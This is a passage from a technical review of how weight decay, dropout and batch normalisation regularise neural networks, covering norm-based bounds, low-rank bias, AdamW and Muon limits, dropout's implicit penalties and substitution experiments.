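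The choice of norm matters too. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that in networks with more than two layers, a separate cap on each unit's weights, such as the max-norm rule, cannot guarantee generalisation unless the width is also limited, because a wider network can spread the same function over more units.

### Margins, spectral norms and a test of weight decay

Neither formula is meaningful without reference to the scale of the outputs. Multiplying the last layer by 10 leaves every classification unchanged but multiplies the norm by 10. It also multiplies the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score, by 10, so *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) divides the norm by the margin. A bound using margins alone would also be invalid, according to *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), because rescaling the weights can enlarge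 every margin without changing any prediction.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, combined the two. They used the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen an input. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound is

error on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + (‖X‖ · R)/(γn)

plus a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample. Here n is the number of examples, ‖X‖ is the norm of all the inputs together, and R is the product of the layers' spectral norms times a correction factor.

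Bartlett and colleagues tested how well R tracks the generalisation gap on AlexNet, an image classifier, trained with plain SGD and no normalisation. During training on CIFAR-10, the gap tracked the product of the spectral norms but not the ordinary weight norm. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

They then added an L2 penalty at several strengths. The normalised margins did not visibly improve, and test error changed only slightly. The network had no normalisation, which is the case where the classical argument should apply best. A result from one architecture doesn't refute that argument, but it suggests that a bound can track generalisation while ordinary weight decay has little effect on the quantity in the bound.

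### Why raw norms are uninformative for normalised layers

Van Laarhoven's objection to the L2 penalty in normalised layers also applies to R. Shrinking a normalised matrix lowers R without changing the margins or the errors, so rescaling can drive the capacity term to zero even for a network that has memorised random labels. The formula therefore cannot be a valid bound for networks with normalised layers.

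After training, batch normalisation uses fixed variances, which act as constant divisors and can be folded into the weight matrices before measuring their size. If training had produced the same weights at a smaller scale, the divisors would be smaller by the same factor and the folded matrices would be the same. The measured size therefore describes the function, but weight decay no longer controls it directly.

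### The balancing argument

Exact results about small norms begin with a symmetry of the ReLU. Consider one hidden unit that contributes a · max(0, w·x) to the output, where w is its vector of incoming weights and a its outgoing weight. Multiplying w by a positive number c and dividing a by c leaves the contribution unchanged. The L2 penalty does change, so a network that minimises loss plus penalty must use the cheapest split. Since (|a| − ‖w‖)² is never negative,

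(a² + ‖w‖²)/2 ≥ |a| · ‖w‖

with equality when |a| = ‖w‖. Take a = 4 and a single incoming weight w = 1. The penalty is (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5. Doubling w and halving a gives a = w = 2, the same function, and a penalty of 4.

At the minimum, then, the penalty on a two-layer network is λ times the sum of the units' strengths |a|‖w‖, as Neyshabur and colleagues proved. This penalty has a constant slope of λ, so it removes a unit entirely if a small initial strength would lower the loss by less than λ times that strength. A squared penalty on strength flattens near zero, so it would keep a slightly useful unit at a reduced size. Weight decay thus limits the total strength of the units and tends to reduce the number in use.

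Training approaches the balanced state gradually. For a unit without a bias, the symmetry means that the gradient changes a² and ‖w‖² by the same amount when steps are very small. The difference a² − ‖w‖² therefore changes only through decay, which multiplies it by (1 − ηλ)² at each step. With the earlier values η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, an initial difference of 15, as in the example, takes about 10,000 steps to fall to 5.5. The calculation does not hold for Adam, which rescales the gradients of a and w separately.

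The argument fails with normalisation. If a normalisation layer with a fixed scale follows w, shrinking w does not change the network's output, so the unit's penalty can get arbitrarily close to a²/2. This is an ordinary squared penalty on the outgoing weight a, and its slope falls to zero as a does instead of staying constant.

### Matrix products and depth

The same reasoning applies to two weight matrices in a row with no non-linearity between them. A matrix stretches its inputs by different factors along perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. The spectral norm is the largest of them, the rank is the number that are not zero, and the weight norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. To build a product W = AB at the lowest cost, A and B should each take the square root of every singular value s. Then

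smallest (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/2 = s₁ + s₂ + …

The sum of the singular values of the product W is its nuclear norm. A product with singular values 5 and 0 and one with singular values 3 and 4 both have a Frobenius norm of 5, but the first has a nuclear norm of 5 and the second has a nuclear norm of 7. Weight decay on the factors therefore favours the first, which has lower rank.

With D matrices in a row, each takes the D-th root of every singular value, and the cost becomes

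(D/2) · (s₁^(2/D) + s₂^(2/D) + …)

For D = 4, the penalty is 4.5 for the rank-one product and 7.5 for the rank-two product, so the ratio rises from 1.4 to 1.67. As D grows, s^(2/D) approaches 1 for every singular value above zero, and the penalty becomes proportional to the rank. The penalty therefore favours low rank more strongly in deeper products.

ReLUs between the matrices make exact formulas much harder to find. *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) describes a result by Timor, Vardi and Shamir that when a sufficiently deep ReLU network fits its data with the smallest possible norm, its top layers have low rank. Like the formulas above, this result describes the best solution, which training may not reach.

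### The functions with the smallest norm

For a single input and one hidden layer, the balancing argument leads to a complete description. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, asked how large the penalty (the sum of squared weights divided by two) must be for a ReLU network of unlimited width to produce a given function f. They left the biases unpenalised. The answer is

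cost(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The first quantity is the total change in slope along the curve. The second uses the slopes at the far left and far right, and it matters for nearly straight functions. For the line f(x) = x, the first quantity is 0 because the slope never changes, but the second is 2 because a network needs two ReLUs facing opposite ways to build the line.

Suppose the data are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Joining them with straight lines gives slopes of 1 and then −1, a total change of 2. Two units, each of strength 1, and a constant produce this tent exactly. Another function could pass through the same points but rise to 2 at x = 0.5. Its slopes would be 4, −2 and −1, a total change of 7. Both functions fit the data perfectly, but weight decay favours the tent because its total change in slope is smaller.

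Savarese and colleagues proved that joining the data points with straight lines attains the minimum cost, provided the two end slopes are suitable. For N data points, some best solution needs at most N + 1 units, however wide the network is. Other functions may have the same cost, because spreading a change of slope over an interval does not raise it. When they fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 units and a penalty of λ = 0.00001, both networks reached the minimum cost of 4.35, but their curves differed.

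The classical claim is exactly right in this setting. A small weight norm rules out curves that bend a lot, and the number of units hardly matters. But the result covers only networks with one hidden layer, and Savarese and colleagues warn that penalising the biases would change it substantially.

*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie and Soudry, 2019) extended the description to several inputs. The smallest weight norm needed to represent a function then depends on the function's higher derivatives, integrated over flat slices of the input space. With d inputs, this norm is finite if the function has more than d + 1 integrable derivatives. That condition is mild for two inputs but hard to interpret for an image with thousands of pixels.

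### Low rank from fading updates

Galanti and colleagues derived low rank from the training process itself, without assuming that training finds the best solution. Under SGD with weight decay, the weights after n more steps are

W_now = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ · W_old − (a weighted sum of the last n gradients)

1. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is the layer's input multiplied by an error signal, which is a matrix of rank one.
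2. A mini-batch of B examples therefore gives a gradient of rank at most B, and n steps give a sum of rank at most nB.
3. Once n is large enough for the old weights to have faded, the current matrix is close to a matrix of rank nB.

In a convolutional layer, each example contributes one rank for every image patch that the filter visits. If m is the number of patches (1 for a fully connected layer) and ε is the allowed distance from the low-rank matrix as a fraction of the weight norm, the rank is at most

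m · B · ln(2/ε) / (ηλ)

This holds late in training, when the norm has stopped changing much from step to step. (Galanti and colleagues write the penalty as λ‖W‖² without the factor of ½, so their formula has 2λ where this one has λ.)

The fading time 1/(ηλ) also governs normalised layers, and the proof holds whether or not normalisation follows the matrix. So any low rank reached this way comes from the training process, even though the result would be a restricted matrix.

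The formula gives these values:

| Layer | ηλ | Batch size | ε | Bound on the rank | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 512 units | 0.00005 | 128 | 0.1 | 7.7 million | 512 |
| The same, one example per step | 0.00005 | 1 | 0.1 | 60,000 | 512 |
| Convolutional, 512 filters, 16 patches | 0.00005 | 128 | 0.1 | 123 million | 512 |
| Test network of Galanti and colleagues, 10,000 units | 0.0016 | 6 | 0.3 | 7,100 | 10,000 |

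At ordinary settings the bound is far above the width, so it excludes nothing. For the 512-unit layer with one example per step, ηλ would have to be more than 100 times larger before the bound excluded anything. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is generally loose. They got it below the width only by training a network 10,000 units wide on CIFAR-10, with mini-batches of six and strong decay. Even there, the bound allows an error of 30% of the norm (ε = 0.3), and at ε = 0.1 it rises above 11,000. The bound is loose partly because it treats every gradient as pointing in a new direction, although gradients from similar examples overlap.

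The theorem also covers only SGD. Adam's rescaling of individual entries generally destroys the gradient's low rank, and Muon's orthogonalisation spreads each update over many directions. The proof therefore does not apply to language models as they are usually trained.

The measurements are more encouraging than the bound. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for up to 500 epochs and estimated each layer's rank by counting the singular values above a thousandth of the largest. The average rank across layers was lower with smaller batches, higher learning rates or stronger decay. Without decay, batch size made little difference. They saw the same trends in fully connected networks, another convolutional network and a small vision transformer. These results support the direction of the prediction, but they provide little evidence about unnormalised layers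 in particular, because most of the networks used batch normalisation.

Low rank is less clearly linked to test accuracy. Among runs that fitted the training data perfectly, smaller batches gave lower rank and better test accuracy. But batch size also changes the noise in training, so low rank may not be what improved accuracy. Galanti and colleagues describe the effect on generalisation as marginal.

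### The rank-two theorem and its assumption

Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, reached a much stronger conclusion for a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error. They found that the first weight matrix V ends up close to a matrix of rank two, or of rank one if the decay coefficient is constant. Their bound does not grow with the batch size or shrink with the learning rate.

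The result is strong because of what it assumes about the end of training. The exact version assumes that the gradient, including the decay term, is zero for every possible mini-batch of a given size. If two mini-batches differ in only one example, both gradients are zero, so the two swapped examples must contribute the same gradient. This holds for any pair, so every example contributes the same rank-one matrix. The decay term has to cancel this matrix, so V must be a multiple of it.

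The assumption is very restrictive. The gradient that an example contributes to V is an error signal multiplied by that example's input, so two examples can contribute the same non-zero matrix only if their inputs are multiples of each other. Any ordinary dataset contains inputs that are not, so the common matrix is zero, and so is V. In practice, the exact assumption therefore describes a network whose first layer has decayed to zero and whose output is constant. Chen and colleagues use the same assumption to prove that low rank improves the generalisation bound.

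They also prove a version for gradients that are merely small. If no mini-batch gradient has a norm above ε, V lies within 2Bε/λ of a matrix of rank one. After training on California house prices with 8,192 hidden units, they found that most gradient norms were below 2 and the largest was below 12. With B = 16 and λ = 1, taking ε = 12 gives a distance of 384. Any matrix with a norm below 384 meets this condition trivially, because it is within 384 of the zero matrix, which also has low rank. A matrix of the same shape as V with entries of typical size 0.1 has a norm of only about 26.

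So the theorem does not explain the experiments, but they do show that strong decay lowers the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. On the housing data, Chen and colleagues found a stable rank near 1 only at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, and V was almost full rank at λ = 0.01 and below. On handwritten digits, the stable rank fell from 600 to about 1 as λ rose from 0.00001 to 1. Batch size had only a weak effect, which fits poorly with the mechanism of Galanti and colleagues. The generalisation gap on the housing data was smallest at λ = 0.05, but training error had risen by then, and a network that fits its training data less closely often has a smaller gap for that reason alone.

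### Limits from AdamW and Muon

The balancing argument assumes an L2 penalty, so it does not apply directly to decoupled decay under AdamW or Muon, which implies a different constraint. An idealised Adam step moves each weight by η in the direction that lowers the loss. Adding decay gives

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ · (±1/λ)

The new weight is a weighted average of the old weight and either 1/λ or −1/λ, so a weight that starts between these limits stays there. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proved the corresponding result for AdamW with gradients computed on the full dataset. If training converges, the final weights satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the loss subject to no weight exceeding 1/λ in size. The proof requires AdamW's running average of squared gradients to decay no faster than its running average of gradients.

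At such a point, each weight either has zero gradient or is at the limit with the loss still pushing it outwards. If the best solution lies inside the limits, decoupled decay therefore need not change it, whereas an L2 penalty pulls every non-zero weight towards zero.

Xie and Li tested the limit on a small two-layer transformer trained on the full Penn Treebank text dataset, with λ = 1 and λ = 2. The largest weight stayed within the respective limits of 1 and 0.5 when the two running averages had suitable memory lengths, but exceeded them at Adam's default values. According to their theory, this happened because ηλ, with a learning rate of about 0.003, was too large relative to the default memory of the squared gradients.

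For language models at λ = 0.1, the limit is 10 per weight. The balance between noisy updates and decay gives a typical weight of about 0.07, more than 100 times smaller. Xie and Li expect weights not to reach the limit when gradient noise is large, and in that case the limit describes little of what decay does.

Muon's updates have a spectral norm of about η, so by the same averaging, decay keeps the spectral norm of each matrix at or below 1/λ. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves this limit, which also holds with noisy gradients, and shows that any excess above it is multiplied by at most 1 − ηλ per step. The paper's proof that Muon also reaches a constrained optimum needs a shrinking learning rate and vanishing gradient noise. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (Huang, 2026) lists a related interpretation of Muon with decay as a form of the Frank–Wolfe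 method, a classical algorithm for minimising a function within a fixed region.

In a ResNet-18 trained with λ = 2, Chen, Li and Liu found that all singular values fell below the limit of 0.5 within about 400 steps and stayed there. Larger image classifiers and language models with 100 million and 300 million weights also stayed within the limits at λ = 2 and λ = 4. At the usual λ = 0.1, the limit for each matrix is 10. If ten layers were at that limit, the product of their spectral norms would be 10¹⁰, which is too large for the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky to usefully control capacity.

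Unlike an L2 penalty, the limits also do not favour few units or low rank. AdamW's limit of 10 allows both the unit with a = 4 and w = 1 and its balanced counterpart with a = w = 2 equally. Muon's limit allows a matrix with every singular value at 10 just as it allows one of rank one.

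## Proofs for injected noise: the penalties inside dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout and batch normalisation add no term to the loss, but both make a unit's output partly random during training. Averaging the loss over that randomness gives the ordinary loss plus an extra term that acts as a penalty. For a few simple types of network, the penalty has an exact formula, which shows what the noise discourages. The formula does not fully describe training, because each step uses a single random draw rather than the average.

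### Dropout in linear regression

Suppose a model predicts ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and dropout keeps each input with probability p. The noisy version of x₁ is x₁/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is x₁ and its variance is ((1 − p)/p) · x₁².

The noisy prediction therefore has mean ŷ. Because the inputs drop out independently, its variance is the sum of the variances of the separate terms. The average squared error is the squared error of the mean prediction plus this variance:

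average of (y − noisy ŷ)² = (y − ŷ)² + ((1 − p)/p) · (w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + …)

For a whole training set, the mean of each squared input over the examples replaces x₁², x₂² and so on.

Suppose the weights are 2 and 0.5, the inputs are 1 and 4, and p = 0.5. The prediction without noise is 4. The four equally likely masks give predictions of 8, 4, 4 and 0. These differ from 4 by 4, 0, 0 and −4, so the average squared difference is 8. The formula also gives 8, with each weight contributing 4.

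Under an L2 penalty, the first weight would account for 94% of the cost, because the squared weights are 4 and 0.25. The L2 penalty also depends on the units of measurement. If the first input is recorded in units a tenth as large, its value becomes 10 and its weight becomes 0.2. The predictions and the dropout penalty stay the same, but the sum of squared weights falls from 4.25 to 0.29. The two penalties agree, up to a constant, only when all inputs have the same mean square.

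A weight, however large, adds nothing to the dropout penalty if its input is zero in every training example. Dropout thus limits how much the predictions depend on each input, while weight decay limits the weights themselves.

### Linear networks with a hidden layer

With dropout on a hidden layer, the same formula applies to the outgoing weights, and the units' activations take the place of the inputs. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, studied a network with one hidden layer, no non-linearity and inputs that are uncorrelated with mean square 1. If unit i has incoming weights vᵢ and outgoing weights uᵢ, its activation has mean square ‖vᵢ‖², and the penalty is

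((1 − p)/p) · (‖u₁‖²‖v₁‖² + ‖u₂‖²‖v₂‖² + …)

The product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ is the unit's strength, as in the balancing argument for weight decay. When each strength is divided between ‖uᵢ‖ and ‖vᵢ‖ to minimise the weight decay penalty, weight decay penalises the sum of the strengths. Dropout penalises the sum of the squared strengths.

- The dropout penalty ignores how a unit's strength is split. With (1 − p)/p = 1, the unit with a = 4 and w = 1 and its balanced version with a = w = 2 both cost 16. The L2 penalty for them is 8.5 and 4.
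- Sharing strength among units lowers the dropout penalty. A total strength of 4 costs 16 in one unit, 8 in two equal units and 1 in sixteen. The cheapest L2 penalty is 4 in every case.

Weight decay therefore tends to remove weak units, while dropout spreads the work over all of them. Mianjy and colleagues proved that in every best solution all hidden units have equal strength, and that any function the network can compute has an equalised version. For r hidden units, the penalty on the product of the two weight matrices is then

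((1 − p)/(p·r)) · (s₁ + s₂ + …)²

which is the squared nuclear norm of the product divided by the width. Like weight decay on two factors, it favours a low-rank product, but every hidden unit stays in use.

The best solution subtracts the same amount from every singular value of the target matrix and sets any that would turn negative to zero. At a fixed dropout rate, the penalty is weaker in a wider layer. For example, if the target has singular values 5 and 1 and p = 0.5, the best product has singular values 3.33 and 0 with 2 hidden units, and 4.73 and 0.73 with 20.

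Mianjy and colleagues used dropout to train linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units. Training reached the predicted minimum, and the differences in strength between hidden units shrank to zero, faster at higher dropout rates.

Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, extended the result to deeper linear networks. There the penalty is at least ν times the squared nuclear norm of the whole product, with equality exactly when the network is equalised. For k hidden layers of width r, their coefficient works out as

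ν = (1 + (1 − p)/(p·r))ᵏ − 1

With p = 0.5 and r = 100, ν is 0.01 for one hidden layer and about 0.10 for ten. If the network has a single output, there is no low-rank structure for the penalty to favour, and the best solution is the ordinary least-squares one divided by 1 + ν. In the one-layer example, dropout's only effect is therefore to shrink all predictions by 1%.

The dependence on width also appears in real data. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, trained a two-factor model to predict film ratings from the MovieLens dataset of 10 million ratings. The penalty here is a nuclear norm that gives more weight to frequently rated films and active users, again squared and divided by the width.

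At width 70, plain SGD ended with a typical test error of 0.83 rating points. Its best intermediate model, which Arora and colleagues picked using the test set, reached 0.79, and dropout with p = 0.7 reached 0.78. The best keep probability fell from 0.9 at width 30 to 0.6, the lowest value tried, at width 190. Yet the coefficient (1 − p)/(p·r) at the best setting stayed between about 0.0035 and 0.006 across these widths. This supports the formula, in which the coefficient, not p alone, sets the strength of the penalty.

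### ReLU networks, the path norm and capacity

For a two-layer ReLU network with squared error, the penalty remains exact. Arora and colleagues write it as

((1 − p)/p) · Σ ‖uⱼ‖² · (mean squared activation of unit j)

If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1 and equally likely to be x or −x, the mean square of a ReLU's output is half that of its summed input. The sum then equals half the squared path norm. The squared path norm is the product of the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, added up over all paths. A unit with incoming weights 3 and 4 and an outgoing weight of 2 has two paths, which contribute 3² × 2² = 36 and 4² × 2² = 64.

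On real data, a small dropout penalty does not guarantee small weights. Arora and colleagues proved that for any number C, there is an input distribution and a one-unit network for which the penalty term is at most 1 but the weight norm exceeds C. The norm-based bounds for unnormalised layers therefore do not apply to a network merely because dropout has kept its penalty small.

They proved a separate generalisation bound instead. Let α be the sum over units of |uⱼ| times the root mean square activation, for a network with one output. If R is the penalty without its factor (1 − p)/p, then α is at most √(r·R), so a small penalty limits α at a given width. The proof assumes that the ReLU retains at least a fraction β of the mean square of every possible summed input, with β no larger than ½. For n examples whose inputs span k independent directions, the bound on the gap is roughly

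16α · √(k/(β·n))

plus a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample.

The guarantee is weak at practical sizes. With n = 12,000, k = 700 and β = ½, roughly the scale of telling two handwritten digits apart, it allows a gap of 5.5α. For a network to output labels of ±1, α must be about 1, so the allowed gap is about 5.5. The squared error between two numbers from −1 to 1 is at most 4, so the guarantee rules out nothing at this scale.

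The formula α/√n still predicts the order of the generalisation gaps seen in experiments. Arora and colleagues trained two-layer networks to distinguish 4s from 7s, with drop rates from 0 to 0.75, and every network fitted its training data perfectly. Higher drop rates gave smaller gaps. They also made the units contribute more equally to the output, which is one way to describe dropout's original aim of preventing co-adaptation, though it may also mean that several units carry redundant features. At a fixed drop rate, this effect weakened as the network grew wider, as the formula predicts.

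### The noise that averaging removes

The gradient at a dropout step is the sum of the ordinary gradient, the gradient of the averaged penalty, and a random remainder with mean zero. The formulas above describe only the penalty. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm* (2023) notes that the remainder comes from removing parameters at random, whereas the noise in SGD comes from choosing examples at random.

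Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, found that both dropout's penalty and its noise helped LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, predict text. They averaged the loss over k dropout masks at each training step, which divides the variance of the dropout noise by k but leaves the average objective, and so the penalty, unchanged. Predictions on held-out text got sharply worse as k rose, although even at k = 32 the network overfitted less than one without dropout. Adding matching random noise to the updates at k = 4 restored the performance of ordinary dropout.

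They also approximated the penalty for losses other than squared error. To second order, dropout on a layer with activations h adds

½ · ((1 − p)/p) · Σ hⱼ² · (second derivative of the loss with respect to hⱼ)

For linear regression, this reduces to the earlier formula. For a classifier or language model, the second derivative contains a factor q(1 − q) for each class with predicted probability q. The factor is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and about 0.01 at q = 0.99, so the penalty falls mostly on predictions that are plausible but uncertain. Simplified versions of the penalty and the noise matched dropout in LSTMs and transformers on three text datasets.

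How much the penalty matters depends on the width and the learning rate. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) studies networks whose output is the average of n units, trained with dropout and squared error. When n is large, masking some of the units hardly changes the average, so the penalty shrinks roughly as 1/n. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay proved that the penalty survives in the limit of infinite width only if the learning rate is of order 1/n or smaller, which is impractically slow, and the keep probability falls as 1/n, so that only a fixed number of units stay active at each step.

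At ordinary learning rates, the mask affects only the updates. Each unit skips a step with probability 1 − p and otherwise moves 1/p times as far. Chizat and colleagues argue that this lets some features take larger steps than the sharpness of the loss would normally allow. In this limit, dropout changes only the path of training and does not rule out any functions. Their proof covers two-layer networks with bounded smooth units, trained on full-dataset gradients, so it is only suggestive for transformers.

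### An exact account of training with dropout

Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, analysed the whole course of training in a simplified setting. A fixed "teacher" network with M hidden units gives random examples noisy labels, and a "student" network with K hidden units trains on a new example at every step. In the limit of many inputs, a small set of differential equations describes training exactly. The equations closely matched a simulation with 50,000 inputs.

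With one teacher unit and two student units, each student unit learns a multiple of the teacher's weights plus an error. Without dropout, both student units train on the same examples and develop similar errors, which add up in the output. With dropout, they often train on different examples, so their errors are less correlated and partly cancel. At p = 0.68, each student unit matched the teacher less closely than without dropout, but the network predicted much better.

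Mori and Mignacco derived the best keep probability for early training, which is lower, meaning more dropout, when the labels are noisier. For this two-unit student with a learning rate of 1, their formula gives about 0.91 with clean labels, 0.77 when the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and 0.34 when the standard deviation is 1.

Dropout can also prevent learning. Student units usually begin by overlapping equally with all the teacher's units and later specialise, each matching a different one. Mori and Mignacco found that when K = M and the learning rate is small, specialisation never happens below a critical keep probability.

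### Replacing dropout with a deterministic penalty

If the averaged penalty were dropout's whole effect, adding it to the loss and removing the masks should give the same results. An ordinary L2 penalty did not match dropout when used this way. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) fitted a single L2 coefficient to each of ten digit classifiers trained with a drop rate of 0.3, then retrained each from the same initial weights with that penalty and no dropout. Median test accuracy was 98.35% with dropout, 97.85% with the fitted penalty and 97.86% with neither, and the fitted penalty did worse than dropout in all ten pairs. The experiment covered only one small architecture, but using the same initial weights makes the comparison clean.

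Penalties derived from dropout do better. In *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022), training with the deterministic penalty reached almost the same test accuracy as dropout and also found flat solutions.

For transformers the results are mixed. In *Explicit Dropout*, Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026) added separate penalties for the query, key, value and feed-forward weights, with tuned coefficients. They compared these penalties with random masks at a drop rate of 0.2, and also tested the two-layer formula of Arora and colleagues. The table gives the best variant of ordinary dropout, the best variant of their penalty, and the two-layer formula applied only to the feed-forward layers. Scores are percentages, averaged over five runs.

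| Task | Ordinary dropout | Penalty of Agrawal and colleagues | Formula of Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 85.5 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 59.1 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| Actions in video, Kinetics features | 64.6 | 64.7 | 57.8 |
| Actions in video, ActivityNet features | 55.9 | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Music genres | 85.0 | 85.8 | 84.8 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that explicit dropout matches or outperforms random dropout. Their results support this on four of the five rows, though mostly by margins close to the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, their penalty was 2.3 points worse. The comparison also slightly favours the penalty because it uses the best of five variants on each task.

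Their deterministic penalty also differs from the exact average over masks. For a linear layer, it reduces to a constant times the layer's mean squared output. With inputs 1 and 4 and weights 2 and −0.5, the output and this penalty are both 0, but the exact dropout penalty at p = 0.5 is 8, because dropping either input would change the prediction. Their penalty did about as well as dropout on four of these rows, but it omits dropout's penalty on inputs whose contributions cancel, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the exact average is enough.

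### Batch normalisation as a source of noise

Batch normalisation's noise comes from the other examples in the mini-batch. Earlier, a summed input of 2 became −1.41 in a mini-batch with 4, 4 and 6. In a mini-batch with 3, 5 and 6, the mean would still be 4 but the variance would be 2.5, and the same 2 would become −1.26.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*, averaged the loss over this randomness. The result is approximately the loss under population normalisation, which uses the fixed mean and variance of the whole training set, plus a penalty on the learned scale γ:

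average loss ≈ loss with population normalisation + ζγ²

They call the extra term gamma decay. Its coefficient ζ is inversely proportional to the batch size B. The derivation is similar to the one for dropout. For a linear unit with squared error and normally distributed summed inputs, the random batch mean adds a variance of γ²/B to the output, and the random batch standard deviation adds about γ²/(2B). So ζ ≈ 3/(2B), which is 0.047 for batches of 32 and 0.0015 for batches of 1,024. For a ReLU unit with a classification loss, ζ also depends on the data and is larger for more active units.

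Luo and colleagues checked the theory on a linear model with 4,096 inputs and no shift term. The error with batch normalisation closely followed that of a model with normalised weights and the predicted gamma decay. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 increased overfitting. Population normalisation with the data-dependent decay outperformed ordinary batch normalisation, whereas a constant decay coefficient hardly helped at large batch sizes. Adding dropout at a rate of 0.1 after each residual block also recovered much of the accuracy lost at 1,024. Batch size also changes the noise in the gradient. Luo and colleagues scaled the learning rate to compensate, but the batch-size comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of noise in the batch statistics.

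Gamma decay restricts the network's function only where the scale γ affects the output. In a plain ReLU network, the next batch normalisation layer cancels that scale, as van Laarhoven pointed out. The injected noise grows in proportion to γ, so the next layer cancels that growth too, and a smaller γ cannot lower the average loss. Explicit weight decay on γ then acts through the effective learning rate, as *Guidelines for the Regularization of Gammas in Batch Normalization* (2022) shows. In ResNet-18, the first change in the direction of γ was roughly inversely proportional to the square of γ's starting size. According to *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019), decay on γ and β improves generalisation only if some path to the output avoids further normalisation, as in residual networks, and the model is already overfitting.

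Noise is probably not the main source of batch normalisation's benefit in every network. *Deconstructing the Regularization of BatchNorm* reports that preventing explosive growth at the final layer recovered a large part of batch normalisation's gain in generalisation. This raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation by 2.9%.

### Why layer normalisation adds no such noise

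Layer normalisation and RMSNorm use only the units of a single example, so the rest of the mini-batch does not affect the result. For fixed weights, an example always produces the same normalised values, which leaves no variance to average over and no counterpart to gamma decay. Any improvement that layer normalisation brings on new data must come from something else, such as its effect on how fast the weights change direction.

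## Substitution experiments: replacing weight decay with a learning-rate schedule or a fixed norm

Substitution experiments test whether weight decay acts only through the effective learning rate. Researchers train one network with weight decay and record its effective learning rate at every step. They then train a second network without weight decay, from the same start and on the same data, and adjust its learning rate or rescale its weights so that its effective learning rate matches the first network's at every step. If the two loss curves match, the effective learning rate is enough to explain weight decay's effect on the loss. If they don't, weight decay also worked in some other way, such as restricting the functions the network could represent.

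Suppose that at some step of training with Adam and weight decay, a network has a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight matrix of norm 50, so its effective learning rate is 0.00002. In a run without decay, the same matrix has grown to a norm of 200. The second run can match the first run's effective learning rate by raising its learning rate to 0.004 or by rescaling the matrix to a norm of 50.

Li and Arora proved that weight decay is equivalent to a learning-rate schedule in an exactly scale-invariant network, so the result of that substitution is already known. Experiments are informative because real networks have output layers, gains and residual connections that break scale invariance.

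### Image classifiers with batch normalisation

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, ran an early version of the substitution test on a 32-layer image classifier with batch normalisation. On CIFAR-100, weight decay raised the network's test accuracy under SGD from 73.6% to 77.7%. Without decay, growing weights reduced the first layer's effective learning rate by a factor of 10 over the first 50 epochs, before any scheduled cut. With decay, the effective rate stayed roughly constant between scheduled cuts.

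The first experiment applied decay to only some layers. The network's last layer is the only one without batch normalisation, so it is the only one where a small norm restricts the functions the network can compute. Decay on that layer made almost no difference, while decay on the convolutional layers produced most of the gain.

They trained without decay and, after every epoch, rescaled each layer to the norm it had at that epoch in the run with decay. Rescaling a batch-normalised layer does not change the network's predictions, so it could only affect later training steps. The rescaling closed almost the whole accuracy gap, and adding decay on the last layer closed the rest.

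The explanation did not apply to every optimiser. K-FAC rescales its updates using an estimate of the curvature of the loss. Without batch normalisation, weight decay raised the accuracy of the same architecture on CIFAR-10 from 85.2% to 90.6% under one version of K-FAC, but only from 85.5% to 86.6% under SGD. Zhang and colleagues showed that in a linear network, decay under this version of K-FAC is equivalent to penalising how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the inputs, which restricts the function the network computes.

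### Language models and low-precision arithmetic

In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the test to language models by training a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 50,000 steps with AdamW. Runs with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3 ended with a lower training loss than a run without decay, though the advantage appeared only late in training. The generalisation gap was close to zero even without decay, so there was no overfitting for decay to prevent.

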